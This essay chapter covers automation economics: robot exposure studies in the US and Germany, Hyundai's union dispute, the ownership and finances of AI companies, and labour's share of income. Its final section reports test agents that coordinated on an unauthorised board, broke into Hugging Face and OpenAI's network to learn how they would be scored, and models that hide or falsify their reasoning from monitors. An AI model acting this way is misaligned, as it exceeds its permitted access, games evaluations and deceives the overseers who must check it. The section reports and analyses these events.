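### Estimating what robots do to a town

Nobody has counted the robots in every town. But economists know from surveys of robot suppliers how many each industry installed nationally, and they know how many people in each region worked in each industry. They combine the two to predict a region's exposure to robots, a technique called a shift-share design:

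exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots it added nationally per thousand of its workers)

Take two invented towns with 10,000 workers each.

| Industry | Robots added per 1,000 workers nationally | Share of jobs in the car town | Share of jobs in the food town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 100 | 20% | 1% |
| Food | 5 | 10% | 30% |
| Everything else | 0 | 70% | 69% |
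| Predicted exposure per 1,000 workers | | 20.5 robots | 2.5 robots |

Suppose employment grows by 1 percent in the car town and 10 percent in the food town. The car town has gained 90 fewer jobs per thousand workers and has 18 more robots per thousand, so each robot seems to have reduced employment by five jobs. The real studies make this comparison across hundreds of regions and adjust for differences such as age, education and trade.

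The method fails if the towns would have grown at different rates anyway. A boom in car sales, for example, could bring a town both robots and jobs. Economists use an instrument to deal with this, as Caprettini and Voth did with clay soil. For robots, economists predict a region's installations from those of the same industries in other countries, which a purely local boom would not affect. This doesn't help if a boom or slump hit an industry in every country at once.

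### Fewer jobs in America

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, applied this method to American commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. The country added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. They estimate that this lowered the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent in the average zone, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Each robot reduced local employment by about six jobs. Some of these were factory jobs, mostly routine manual work, and others were lost in shops, building firms and personal services because local people had less to spend.

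The national loss is smaller than the local one, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and from the profits. But the national figure comes less directly from the data, because it depends on a model of how regions trade with one another. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs, fewer than three in every thousand.

Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment, but they did not find the same damage when they looked at computers and other equipment. Private American firms owned all these machines and used them under the same laws, so the technology made a difference even where ownership didn't vary.

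### No overall loss in Germany

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied the American method to 402 German districts from 1994 to 2014 and found no effect on total employment, although Germany installed far more robots. The average district's predicted increase was 4.6 robots per thousand workers. If each robot had eliminated six jobs, as in America, the district would have lost about 28 jobs per thousand workers.

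German factories lost about 1.7 jobs for each robot, but districts gained about two jobs per robot outside manufacturing, mostly in firms that sell services such as cleaning, security and computing to other businesses.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | Fewer | About 1.7 fewer per robot |
| Other local jobs | Fewer | About 2 more per robot |
| All local jobs | About 6 fewer per robot | No clear change |
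| Average local wages | Lower | No clear change |

The German gains and losses are less certain than they look in the table. Dauth and colleagues give two measures of uncertainty, and by the stricter one neither the factory losses nor the service gains are statistically significant. The American study stops before the 2008 recession. When Dauth and colleagues also stop in 2007, the German factory losses shrink by more than two-thirds, which makes the contrast between the countries sharper.

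The labour share seems to have fallen in both countries. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that American industries that adopted more robots became more productive while their labour share fell. An earlier version of the German study, *Adjusting to Robots* (2018), found that productivity rose and the labour share fell in regions more exposed to robots. The 2021 article does not include this result, so it deserves less weight than the job figures. If it is right, German institutions protected jobs but did not prevent the fall in the labour share.

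Robots also made factory work safer in both countries, according to research summarised in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). A robot that takes over dangerous work prevents injuries regardless of how much say the workers have.

### Who lost the German factory jobs

Dauth and colleagues followed individual Germans through social security records. The people who already worked in factories in 1994 lost surprisingly little. Robots made them more likely to be at the same plant twenty years later, though less likely to have moved to another factory. Together these changes account for only about a sixth of the lost factory jobs. Just over half of the lost jobs would have gone to young people starting work, and most of the rest to the unemployed or to people moving from other sectors.

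Over twenty years, a worker in an industry heavily exposed to robots spent about 171 more days with their original employer than a worker in a lightly exposed industry. Before 1994, workers in the industries that later adopted more robots were no more likely to stay with their employers, so the robots probably contributed to the difference. Around three-quarters of the additional workers who stayed moved to a different occupation with the same employer, usually one with better pay and less routine work.

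Average earnings hardly changed, but the effects varied widely between workers. Over the twenty years, machine operators in heavily exposed industries lost about 41 percent of a year's pay compared with operators in lightly exposed ones. Workers who had to leave their plant also lost money, while university graduates gained.

Many young people found work in services, and in the exposed regions more of them went to university and fewer into apprenticeships. They may have ended up better off than if they had gone into a factory, but Dauth and colleagues do not settle the question.

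### Works councils and board seats

German employees can influence decisions about robots in ways that most Americans cannot. One is by electing a works council, which they can do in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. The employer must inform and consult the council about new technology, and needs its agreement on matters such as working hours and equipment that can monitor staff. The council cannot veto a robot or call a strike, but if a major reorganisation threatens the workforce, it can usually insist on a plan that compensates the people who lose out.

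Employees also elect members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees a company's managers. Their representatives hold a third of the seats in companies with more than 500 employees and half in those with more than 2,000. Shareholders can still win a tied vote because they effectively choose the chairman, who has a second vote.

Dauth and colleagues had no direct measure of either institution, so they split the country by the share of workers who belonged to a union in 1993, as a rough guide to how well regions protected their workers. For each extra robot per thousand workers, factory employment fell by 0.26 percent in the more unionised half and 0.75 percent in the less unionised half. Workers' tendency to stay at their plant was twice as strong in the more unionised half.

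This is what the control argument predicts, but it is weak evidence. The estimates for the two halves are so imprecise that chance could easily explain the gap. Unionised regions may also differ in other ways, as Dauth and colleagues acknowledge.

They conclude that strong protection for existing workers shifts the losses onto the young, which resembles the complaint against the croppers and the dockers. But comparing more and less unionised regions gives this conclusion little support. Young people lost fewer factory jobs to robots in the more unionised regions, and they bore about half the total loss in both groups of regions. On these figures, unions seem to have reduced the loss for newcomers as well as for members.

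The evidence on employee board seats is better, because a change in the law made a comparison possible. Until August 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give employees a third of the board seats. Companies founded after that date had to do so only if they had at least 500 employees, while older ones remained subject to the old rule. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Employee board seats had no effect on wages or the labour share. If anything, companies with employees on the board invested more.

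The finding about investment suggests that the hold-up problem did not deter these companies. The finding about wages is a problem for advocates of board seats, since giving employees a legal say in the company's decisions did not change how its income was divided. Employees had only a third of the seats, however, so owners could outvote them. The companies were also mostly small, so the result may not hold at a carmaker where employees have half the seats.

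### Cars, exports and German robot makers

Other differences between the countries, most importantly the car industry, could explain why Germany avoided an overall loss. German carmakers and their suppliers added more than 100 robots per thousand workers in twenty years, far more than most industries. Dauth and colleagues estimated the effects of these robots separately from those of robots in other industries.

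| Change in employment for each extra robot per 1,000 workers | Robots in the car industry | Robots in other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Factory jobs | −0.44% | −0.47% |
| Other jobs | +0.71% | +0.07% |
| All jobs | +0.08% | −0.09% |

Factory jobs fell by nearly the same amount whether robots were installed in the car industry or in other industries, but almost all the new service jobs came with the car industry's robots. There is little sign that other industries' losses were offset, though the figures are again imprecise. German works councils and employment law cover all these industries, so they can't easily explain why only car regions gained.

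Dauth and colleagues suggest that the German car industry did so well because of its exports. If robots let a plant build each car with a fifth less labour, the plant must sell 25 percent more cars to keep everybody employed, and a company that sells all over the world has a better chance of doing so. The results barely changed when they adjusted for trade with China and eastern Europe. Exports could still be the explanation, since German carmakers had large markets elsewhere, and robots may themselves have helped them to export.

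If exports are the reason, other countries cannot all copy Germany. The same 2026 paper on disability insurance cites evidence from France and Spain that firms with robots grow by taking business from their competitors. Robots may therefore have saved some German jobs by eliminating jobs at car factories in other countries, and a study of German districts cannot detect that.

Germany's robot makers, of which Kuka in Augsburg is one of the best known, probably explain little of the difference between the two countries. The studies compare regions by the robots their industries used, so jobs at a robot factory would improve the result only if the factory was in a region that also used many robots. Germany's gains also came in business services instead of manufacturing. The United States has robot-related work too. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that about two-thirds of a robot's cost goes to local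 specialists who install, program and maintain it.

The argument that worker power mattered is stronger for who lost out than for how many jobs there were. Firing costs and works councils plausibly explain why German firms retrained their existing workers, although the firms may also have wanted to keep people who knew the plant. Foreign customers explain the new service jobs at least as well as worker power does. Acemoglu and Restrepo did not follow individual workers, so there is no American figure comparable to the German one on who kept their jobs.

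### Hyundai's humanoid robots

South Korea has more robots per worker than Germany, and in 2026 its largest carmaker fought with its union over future automation. Hyundai Motor Group plans to use about 25,000 Atlas humanoid robots on Hyundai and Kia production lines over the next few years. It is training them at a new centre in the US state of Georgia (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). Hyundai also owns all of Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas (Carscoops, 2026, *Hyundai Now Fully Owns The Robot Maker*). The group would therefore profit from making the robots and save the wages of the workers they replace.

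The union insisted that Hyundai could not bring the robots into its plants without a labour agreement. In June it was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protection against Atlas, according to Lee (2026) in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), Hyundai replied in July that the dispute was about pay and conditions, and that the first Atlas robots would go to an American plant in 2028.

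The strikes began in July and included the union's first full-day walkout in ten years. Hyundai lost about 55,200 vehicles and 2.3 trillion won in sales because of them. Carscoops' headline describes the strikes as an attempt to stop the robot maker, which seems overstated. Herald Economy's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026) lists the main disputes as pay, bonuses, the retirement age and the reinstatement of dismissed workers.

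Union members approved a settlement on 31 August with 61.55 percent of the vote. They got a rise of 100,000 won a month (about $72), a large bonus and 15 company shares each. Hyundai promised to hire 500 technical workers by the end of 2028 and to withdraw ten legal claims against the union. The reported terms do not include a union veto over robots.

Hyundai did promise the union that the two sides would "transparently share information on new projects", according to Prokerala's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026). Hyundai also said the union agreed that robotics was essential to the company's survival. This is Hyundai's account, and the union may have meant something more guarded.

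The shares give workers a small stake in any profits from the robots. If all 39,638 members receive them, the total will be about 595,000 shares, well under 1 percent of the company.

Hyundai's Korean union has plenty of bargaining power, since it can stop 55,200 cars from being built, but it used most of that power on pay, much as Hollywood's writers used theirs on health insurance. Waiting to bargain over the Atlas robots weakens its position. The robots will start work in Georgia, where the union has no members, and by the time Hyundai wants them in Korea it will know what they can do. If the union then refuses them, the company could build more of its cars in Georgia.

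## Who owns AI and who receives its gains

Hyundai's Korean workers won a tiny stake in the company whose robots may replace them. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, raises the same issue on a much larger scale. A handful of companies own the models, and most people whose work the models can do have little or no stake in those companies.

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) applies the control argument to AI, writing that bargaining power, wage distribution and market concentration "shape outcomes more than the technology itself". Wage distribution is itself an outcome, so it is odd to list it as a cause. Makrehchi also relies on an analogy with the Industrial Revolution, arguing that factories were harmless in themselves and that concentrated ownership caused the trouble. The croppers are a counter-example, because the shearing frame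 would probably have ended their trade whoever owned it.

### Shares without votes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose who owns it. Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Neither can vote its shares. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the seven founders' combined stake at 12.6 percent.

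Anthropic's founders nevertheless control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a single special share, which is held by a company they set up and carries no right to income (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors, and its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so the founders will largely run the company until enough of them leave.

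Anthropic is an unusually clear case of ownership separated from control. Amazon and Google have no formal say in what it does, but they will receive more of its profits than the people who run it.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation took about 26 percent of the company and the power to appoint the company's board, while Microsoft took about 27 percent. OpenAI has since sold more shares, so both stakes are probably smaller now. Alphabet owns Google's models, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the shareholder votes.

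Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable computers can run the models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of the best models of this kind. A developer that releases its weights gives up most of its control over how people use the model and much of the income it could have earned by charging for access.

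Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in June that AI should be broadly distributed instead of belonging to a few companies or governments (Business Today, *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power*, 2026). But many people can use a technology that only a few own. Makrehchi finds that personal computers, the internet and mobile phones spread quickly among users while a few firms dominated production.

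Small investors can now buy into Anthropic, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expects index funds and workplace pensions to spread ownership further over time. These new owners will be buying after a large rise. At the offer price of $83 a share, Amazon and Google had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on an investment of about $51 billion. The first public trades were at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anyone who bought at that price was down about 15 percent by mid-afternoon.

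### Landlords of the models

Model developers rent most of their computers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The company has signed computing contracts worth $630 billion, about 70 percent of which it can't cancel.

Anthropic is in much the same position as a Nottinghamshire knitter with a rented frame. It has promised to pay Google at least $121 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". Spread evenly, the two contracts cost nearly $7 billion a quarter, which Anthropic would owe even if its sales halved.

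The cloud companies also resell Claude to their own customers and keep a fee. Lichtenberg reports that these sales brought in 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The arrangement lets Amazon, Google and Microsoft see Anthropic's prices while they sell competing models. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies may also put their own computing needs first. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

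Amazon and Google therefore have a good deal of influence over Anthropic without any votes. Anthropic is still much better placed than a knitter, because it has several cloud companies to choose from and more than $120 billion in cash.

Chip makers may be doing best of all. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, earned $72.9 billion on sales of $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025, a profit of 56 cents on each dollar of sales. It has also bought shares in Anthropic, as have the chip companies AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

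### Revenue, profit and loss

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes OpenAI's recovery to demand for its newer models and business products. OpenAI's loss also grew, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The table compares OpenAI's third quarter with Anthropic's. The OpenAI margin comes from *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting by the Chinese financial site 金融界, and the Anthropic figures come from Mowshowitz.

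| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | nearly 50% | 45% |
| Operating result per dollar of revenue | $1.09 loss | 11 cents profit |

Anthropic has about 63 percent of the two companies' combined revenue. Google's share of the market is harder to state because it sells its models as part of a much larger business.

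The operating results leave out pay in shares, which cost OpenAI another $2.6 billion. Including it, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar it took in. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, $72.4 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion headline loss for the first half of the year was an accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors could convert into shares had become more valuable. The company's operating loss was only $693 million.

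OpenAI's users pay much less for its service than it costs to provide, and its investors cover the difference. Its suppliers and partners are paid whether or not it makes a profit. For example, under the agreement described in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026), Microsoft gets a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, which would be $2 billion for the quarter.

Anthropic's owners have gained mostly through the share price. At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, roughly 200 times its annualized third-quarter operating profit. That price makes sense only if investors expect profits to grow enormously.

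Little of Anthropic's revenue goes to its workers, because it has so few. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September and took in more than $3 million per employee in three months. If each employee cost $1 million a year, which is a guess, payroll would be about 8 percent of revenue. When a company replaces staff with Claude, most of the money goes to the owners of chips, buildings and power plants, though some pays wages at those suppliers.

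### What has reached workers so far

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in January 2026 that workers in American business outside farming received 53.8 percent of its output in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The share had been above 60 percent in 2000, and most of the fall came before AI chatbots were available, so AI can explain only a small part of it.

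Studies of individual workplaces find that AI clearly raises output, and Marciniak (2026) collects several in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. In an experiment with 453 professionals, those who used ChatGPT for writing tasks took 40 percent less time and produced better work. In another study, 5,172 customer-support agents solved 15 percent more problems an hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced improved most.

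Higher output does not determine who gets the money. Suppose a support agent earns $20 an hour and solves four problems an hour, so each problem costs the firm $5 in wages. With an AI assistant she solves 4.6, and the cost falls to about $4.35. The firm could raise her pay to $23, cut its price by 65 cents per problem, or keep the 65 cents as profit. It could also handle the same number of problems with 87 agents instead of 100.

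Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Markets*, measured how much of the gain from chatbots reached workers' pay in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations and matched the answers to official pay records. Chatbot users saved about 3 percent of their time on average, and only 3 to 7 percent of that gain showed up in their pay. At 5 percent, a worker earning $4,000 a month would save time worth $120 and receive $6 of it. Overall, the chatbots had no measurable effect on hours or earnings.

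Around two-thirds of Danish workers belong to a union, yet strong unions evidently did not secure much of the gain, which is mild evidence against the control argument. However, the gain was small and easy for both sides to overlook in bargaining. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, and the tools of 2026 do far more.

The losses are easier to find among people who were not yet in a job or never had a secure one. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady, and pay hardly changed. German factories adjusted to robots in much the same way, by hiring fewer young people. Technology companies were also cutting back after a hiring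 boom, which could account for some of the fall in the American data. However, the fall persisted when the economists compared workers within the same firms.

Marciniak also cites a study of freelancers who sold writing and images online. Their work and earnings fell after ChatGPT and AI image generators appeared, and a strong record did not protect them. Nobody owed them notice or retraining, and their customers could get some of the same work done for almost nothing.

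Some gains have also gone to growing firms and the people they hire. Another of Marciniak's studies found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, with these gains concentrated among the larger firms.

### The poorer half's share

A short formula shows why ownership might matter much more in future. Call the labour share *s*. Suppose the poorer half of a country's people receive a fraction *p* of all pay and a fraction *k* of all income from capital. Then

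poorer half's share of income = *s* × *p* + (1 − *s*) × *k*

The table shows what happens as the labour share falls, with *p* set at 20 percent and *k* at 2.5 percent. Both values are illustrative, though 2.5 percent is close to the poorer half's share of American household wealth in the Federal Reserve's accounts.

| Labour share | From pay | From capital | Poorer half's share | Growth in total income needed to stay level |
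|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12% | 1% | 13% | – |
| 30% | 6% | 1.75% | 7.75% | 68% |
| 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 420% |

At a labour share of 30 percent, the poorer half's share of total income falls from 13 to 7.75 percent, so they are better off in absolute terms only if total income grows by more than about 68 percent. Without any growth, they would need to own 10 percent of the capital, four times as much as before, to keep their 13 percent.

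Keeping incomes level is a low standard, since they usually grow anyway. Suppose total income starts at 100 and the poorer half receives 13. Without AI, total income grows by 2 percent a year for thirty years, the poorer half keeps its 13 percent share, and its income rises to 23.5. With AI, total income grows by 3 percent a year, but the labour share falls by half, and the poorer half's income rises only to 18.8. They are richer than their parents were, but about a fifth poorer than they would have been without AI.

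The calculation also holds *p* fixed, which may be too pessimistic. If AI helps the least experienced most, as it did in the support centre, pay could become more equal. With a labour share of 50 percent and the poorer half receiving 25 percent of pay, their share of total income would be 13.75 percent, slightly more than at the start. But if the labour share fell far enough, more equal pay would no longer make up for the loss, because there would be too little pay to divide.

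The formula describes what the market would give the poorer half before taxes and benefits. In most rich countries, taxes and benefits move a good deal of income to that half.

### Will the return on capital stay high?

Economists used to reassure people worried about automation that the whole gain would go to wages in the long run. They argued that machines raise the return on capital, which leads people to save more, and that the extra capital then brings the return back down to where it was.

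In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) model an economy where fortunes eventually get spent or broken up, so savings never rise enough to push the return on wealth back down to its level before automation. The productivity gain therefore goes partly to wages and partly to owners of wealth. If a machine saves only a little money, wages can stagnate.

A persistently higher return also widens the gap in wealth. Suppose a family has $1 million and spends 3 percent of it every year. After thirty years it has about $1.35 million at a return of 4 percent, and about $2.4 million at 6 percent. A family with no savings has nothing in either case. In the formula, *k* falls for the poorer half at the same time as *s* does. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo think this explains part of the rise in American inequality since 1980, a period when machines were far less capable than today's.

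*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, takes the argument about ownership to the extreme case in which robots can do all human work. The title refers to Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth tends to concentrate when the return on it exceeds the rate of economic growth. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A bakery's second oven adds less than its first unless the owner hires someone to use it, so buying more ovens lowered the return on each and raised the demand for bakers. If robots can do everything a baker does, the owner can buy a robot with every oven, and the return need not fall. Everyone then lives off capital, and whoever saves most and invests best grows steadily richer relative to everyone else.

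They add that small investors had little access to the leading AI companies while these were private. Anthropic's listing weakens that point somewhat, but Amazon and Google had already made most of their gain by then.

Critics mostly attack the premises. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, replied in *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep wanting things made or done by other people. If they do, spending will shift towards whatever machines can't supply, and labour's share of income will not reach zero. Handloom weavers gained in this way from cheap yarn, but only for a generation.

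Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Dos Capital* that the essay assumes property rights will survive and people will stay in charge of machines more capable than they are. If owners lose control of AI, it matters much less who holds the shares. His objection makes the essay's forecast of who ends up rich hard to rely on, though it does not improve the poorer half's prospects.

Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), ask whether the winners from AI could compensate the losers. They could, because a machine that replaces workers raises total output. Suppose total income grows from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 30. The poorer half's income drops from 13 to 11.6, and the richer half's rises from 87 to 138.4. Making up the poorer half's loss would take 1.4, less than 3 percent of the richer half's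 gain of 51.4.

Korinek and Stiglitz also explain where the money for compensation could come from with little harm. When labour gets cheaper, owners of things that machines need and nobody can quickly make more of, such as land, receive a windfall. Taxing it does not discourage useful work, because the owners did nothing to earn it. Ricardo's warning still applies to capital that can move abroad, and collecting even a small tax requires power, so the result shows only that compensation is affordable.

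### How much innovators keep

Economic historians usually reply that the owners of new technology keep very little of its value. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) compared productivity growth with company profits above a normal return between 1948 and 2001, and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value their innovations created. The rest went mostly to customers, through lower prices and better goods. If AI followed the average and created $1 trillion of value a year, its inventors would earn about $22 billion of it.

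Competition from open-weight models limits what frontier developers can charge. Suppose an open-weight model can draft a contract for $1 of computing, and a frontier model does it slightly better, saving the customer $3 in corrections. The contract may be worth $500 to the customer, but the frontier developer cannot charge more than $4, because the customer would switch to the open-weight model. The developer can earn money only on its lead, which it has to renew every few months.

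OpenAI's losses fit this picture, and 金融界 reports that the company has cut the price of its latest models to win business customers. Marciniak notes that smaller models, rented computers and open-weight releases make the market easier to enter, and that the gap between the best closed and open models narrowed considerably in 2024. He adds that newcomers still need advanced chips and large data centres. Anyone running an open model has to pay for those, so price competition among developers may shift profit to chip makers and cloud companies rather than eliminate it.

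Nordhaus's figure is an average across thousands of inventions, and some firms did far better. It also measures a different division from the one in the formula, because he compared innovators with everybody else, including employers. A bank that replaces its clerks with a cheap open model is a customer in this comparison. It may pass the saving on to depositors if other banks compete with it, or keep it as profit if they don't. The clerks lose their jobs even if the AI developer earns almost nothing.

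Low prices would help workers by raising what their income buys. In the formula this counts as growth in total income, and it is probably the best hope of exceeding 68 percent. The gain would be largest for things AI can make cheaply, such as legal advice or tutoring, and smallest for rent.

The ownership claim is therefore stronger for capital in general than for AI companies. How profitable Anthropic or its rivals become depends largely on how much better their models are than the next-best one. The clerks' share of the gain depends on what they own, what other work they can find, and what their government does.

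### Losing political weight

Compensation is a political decision, and Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that workers may lose the power to demand it. They draw on the example of oil-rich countries. A government funded by taxes on working people has reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and listen to them, but one funded by oil needs only the wells and people to guard them. If AI does most of the work, Drago and Laine say, governments and companies will get their income from data centres, and ordinary people will matter to them about as much as citizens matter to the government of a badly run oil state.

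The evidence on whether oil weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil may threaten democracy most where institutions are already weak.

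Pensioners are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work, but they have kept their political influence in rich democracies, where governments court them because they vote. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners rely on rules that working people helped to establish and still support through their taxes and strikes. There has not yet been a democracy in which most adults are in the pensioners' position.

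Workers lose bargaining power when their employer no longer needs them, because a strike would then cost the employer nothing. The East Coast dockers and Hyundai's union won their raises by stopping work, and Hollywood's actors evidently saw this danger when they restricted the use of digital replicas during strikes. Workers who lost this power would still have the vote, which most handloom weavers lacked.

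The columnist Joel Kotkin thinks technology companies already outrank most governments. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), he writes that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. The comparison is misleading if it refers to national output, because a company's market value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while output covers one year's production. Italy also has powers that Apple lacks, such as taxing, fining and imprisoning people.

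A former head of a Bay Area business group told Kotkin that technology executives go along with their staff's politics because they "fear their employees". Anthropic gives a milder warning in its filing, that staff who joined for its safety mission may leave if they think the company has abandoned it. These workers have real influence over powerful owners because they are scarce. Mowshowitz reads the same filing as a plan to build AI that improves itself. If that plan works, the company will depend less on those employees, and their case would be one of the first tests of Drago and Laine's prediction.

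## AI systems that their owners cannot fully control

People who argue over who should own a machine assume that someone can decide what it does. A stocking frame or a power loom did only what its design and its operator made it do. That is less true of the strongest AI models, and if nobody can direct a system, giving it to a different owner will not change much. The political theorist Langdon Winner raised an earlier version of this objection in 1980, with nuclear power as his most pressing example.

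### Machines with politics of their own

Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, accepted that a machine's effects depend on the social system around it. But he thought this view, taken literally, implies that "technical things do not matter at all". On that reading, a historian who knew who held power would have nothing left to explain.

Winner argued that the politics of many technologies depend on their design and setting. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost, and a different owner might never have bought them, but McCormick used them to replace the skilled moulders who had organised the union. He abandoned the machines after three years.

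He thought other technologies allow no such choice. A state that keeps atomic bombs, whether a democracy or a dictatorship, needs a strict chain of command closed to outside influence, so the only decision that matters much is whether to have the bomb at all.

Winner traced this kind of argument back to Friedrich Engels, who in 1872 asked anarchists to imagine that workers had taken over the cotton mills. Engels wrote that the steam engine would still fix their hours, and that a big factory's machinery was "much more despotic" than small capitalists had ever been. He probably overstated this. General Electric's lathe operators later ran their section without a foreman, and Coventry's ribbon weavers had already used a shared steam engine to drive looms in their own cottages. Winner was also wary of such claims, because managers use practical necessity to dismiss arguments about liberty or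 justice. He concluded that people may be able to rearrange some parts of a system but not others.

Advanced AI may be a harder case than the bomb. A government can keep control of its bombs if it accepts a rigid hierarchy, and a stored bomb does nothing until somebody uses it. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can take steps that nobody ordered.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

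In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

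The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, then got into part of OpenAI's own research network. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot" and says it did not help the agents on the test. Some agents that found the message board declined to take part.

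OpenAI says an alert on 19 July led its staff to the break-in and that it then told Hugging Face. California's attorney general, who is suing the company, says OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. By both accounts, OpenAI did not know for days what its agents were doing.

OpenAI could not control how its agents worked during those days, but it could still stop them. Once it understood what had happened, it stopped the tests, locked away the main model involved and paused some training. A different owner could also have stopped the agents, and might have done so sooner. An internal team had noticed suspicious activity in late May. A month later, staff looked into a security alert and decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

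Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also broke into real systems during testing. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Control of these companies differs. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic elect most of its directors, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Similar failures under different forms of control count against the argument that control matters more than the technology. But all three companies compete for the same customers, so the comparison does not include an owner without a product to sell.

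OpenAI's follow-up tests are better evidence for the other side, because the owner's choice of safeguards greatly changed how the same model behaved. The model's tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave it the instructions and surrounding software that the public version of ChatGPT uses. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It calculates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

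The company calculated these figures itself, in hindsight, and a hundredfold reduction still leaves some risk. If 700 agents had attacked without the safeguards, about seven might still have attacked with them. Seven might be too few to carry out a complicated attack, but a more capable model might need only one agent.

### Doubts inside the laboratories

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the reporter Madison Mills. Her article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of her sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it for the people checking.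 Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want to stop training new models.

Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and "many" is vague. Still, these employees have seen the models, and their companies would profit from releasing the models, so their doubts deserve some weight.

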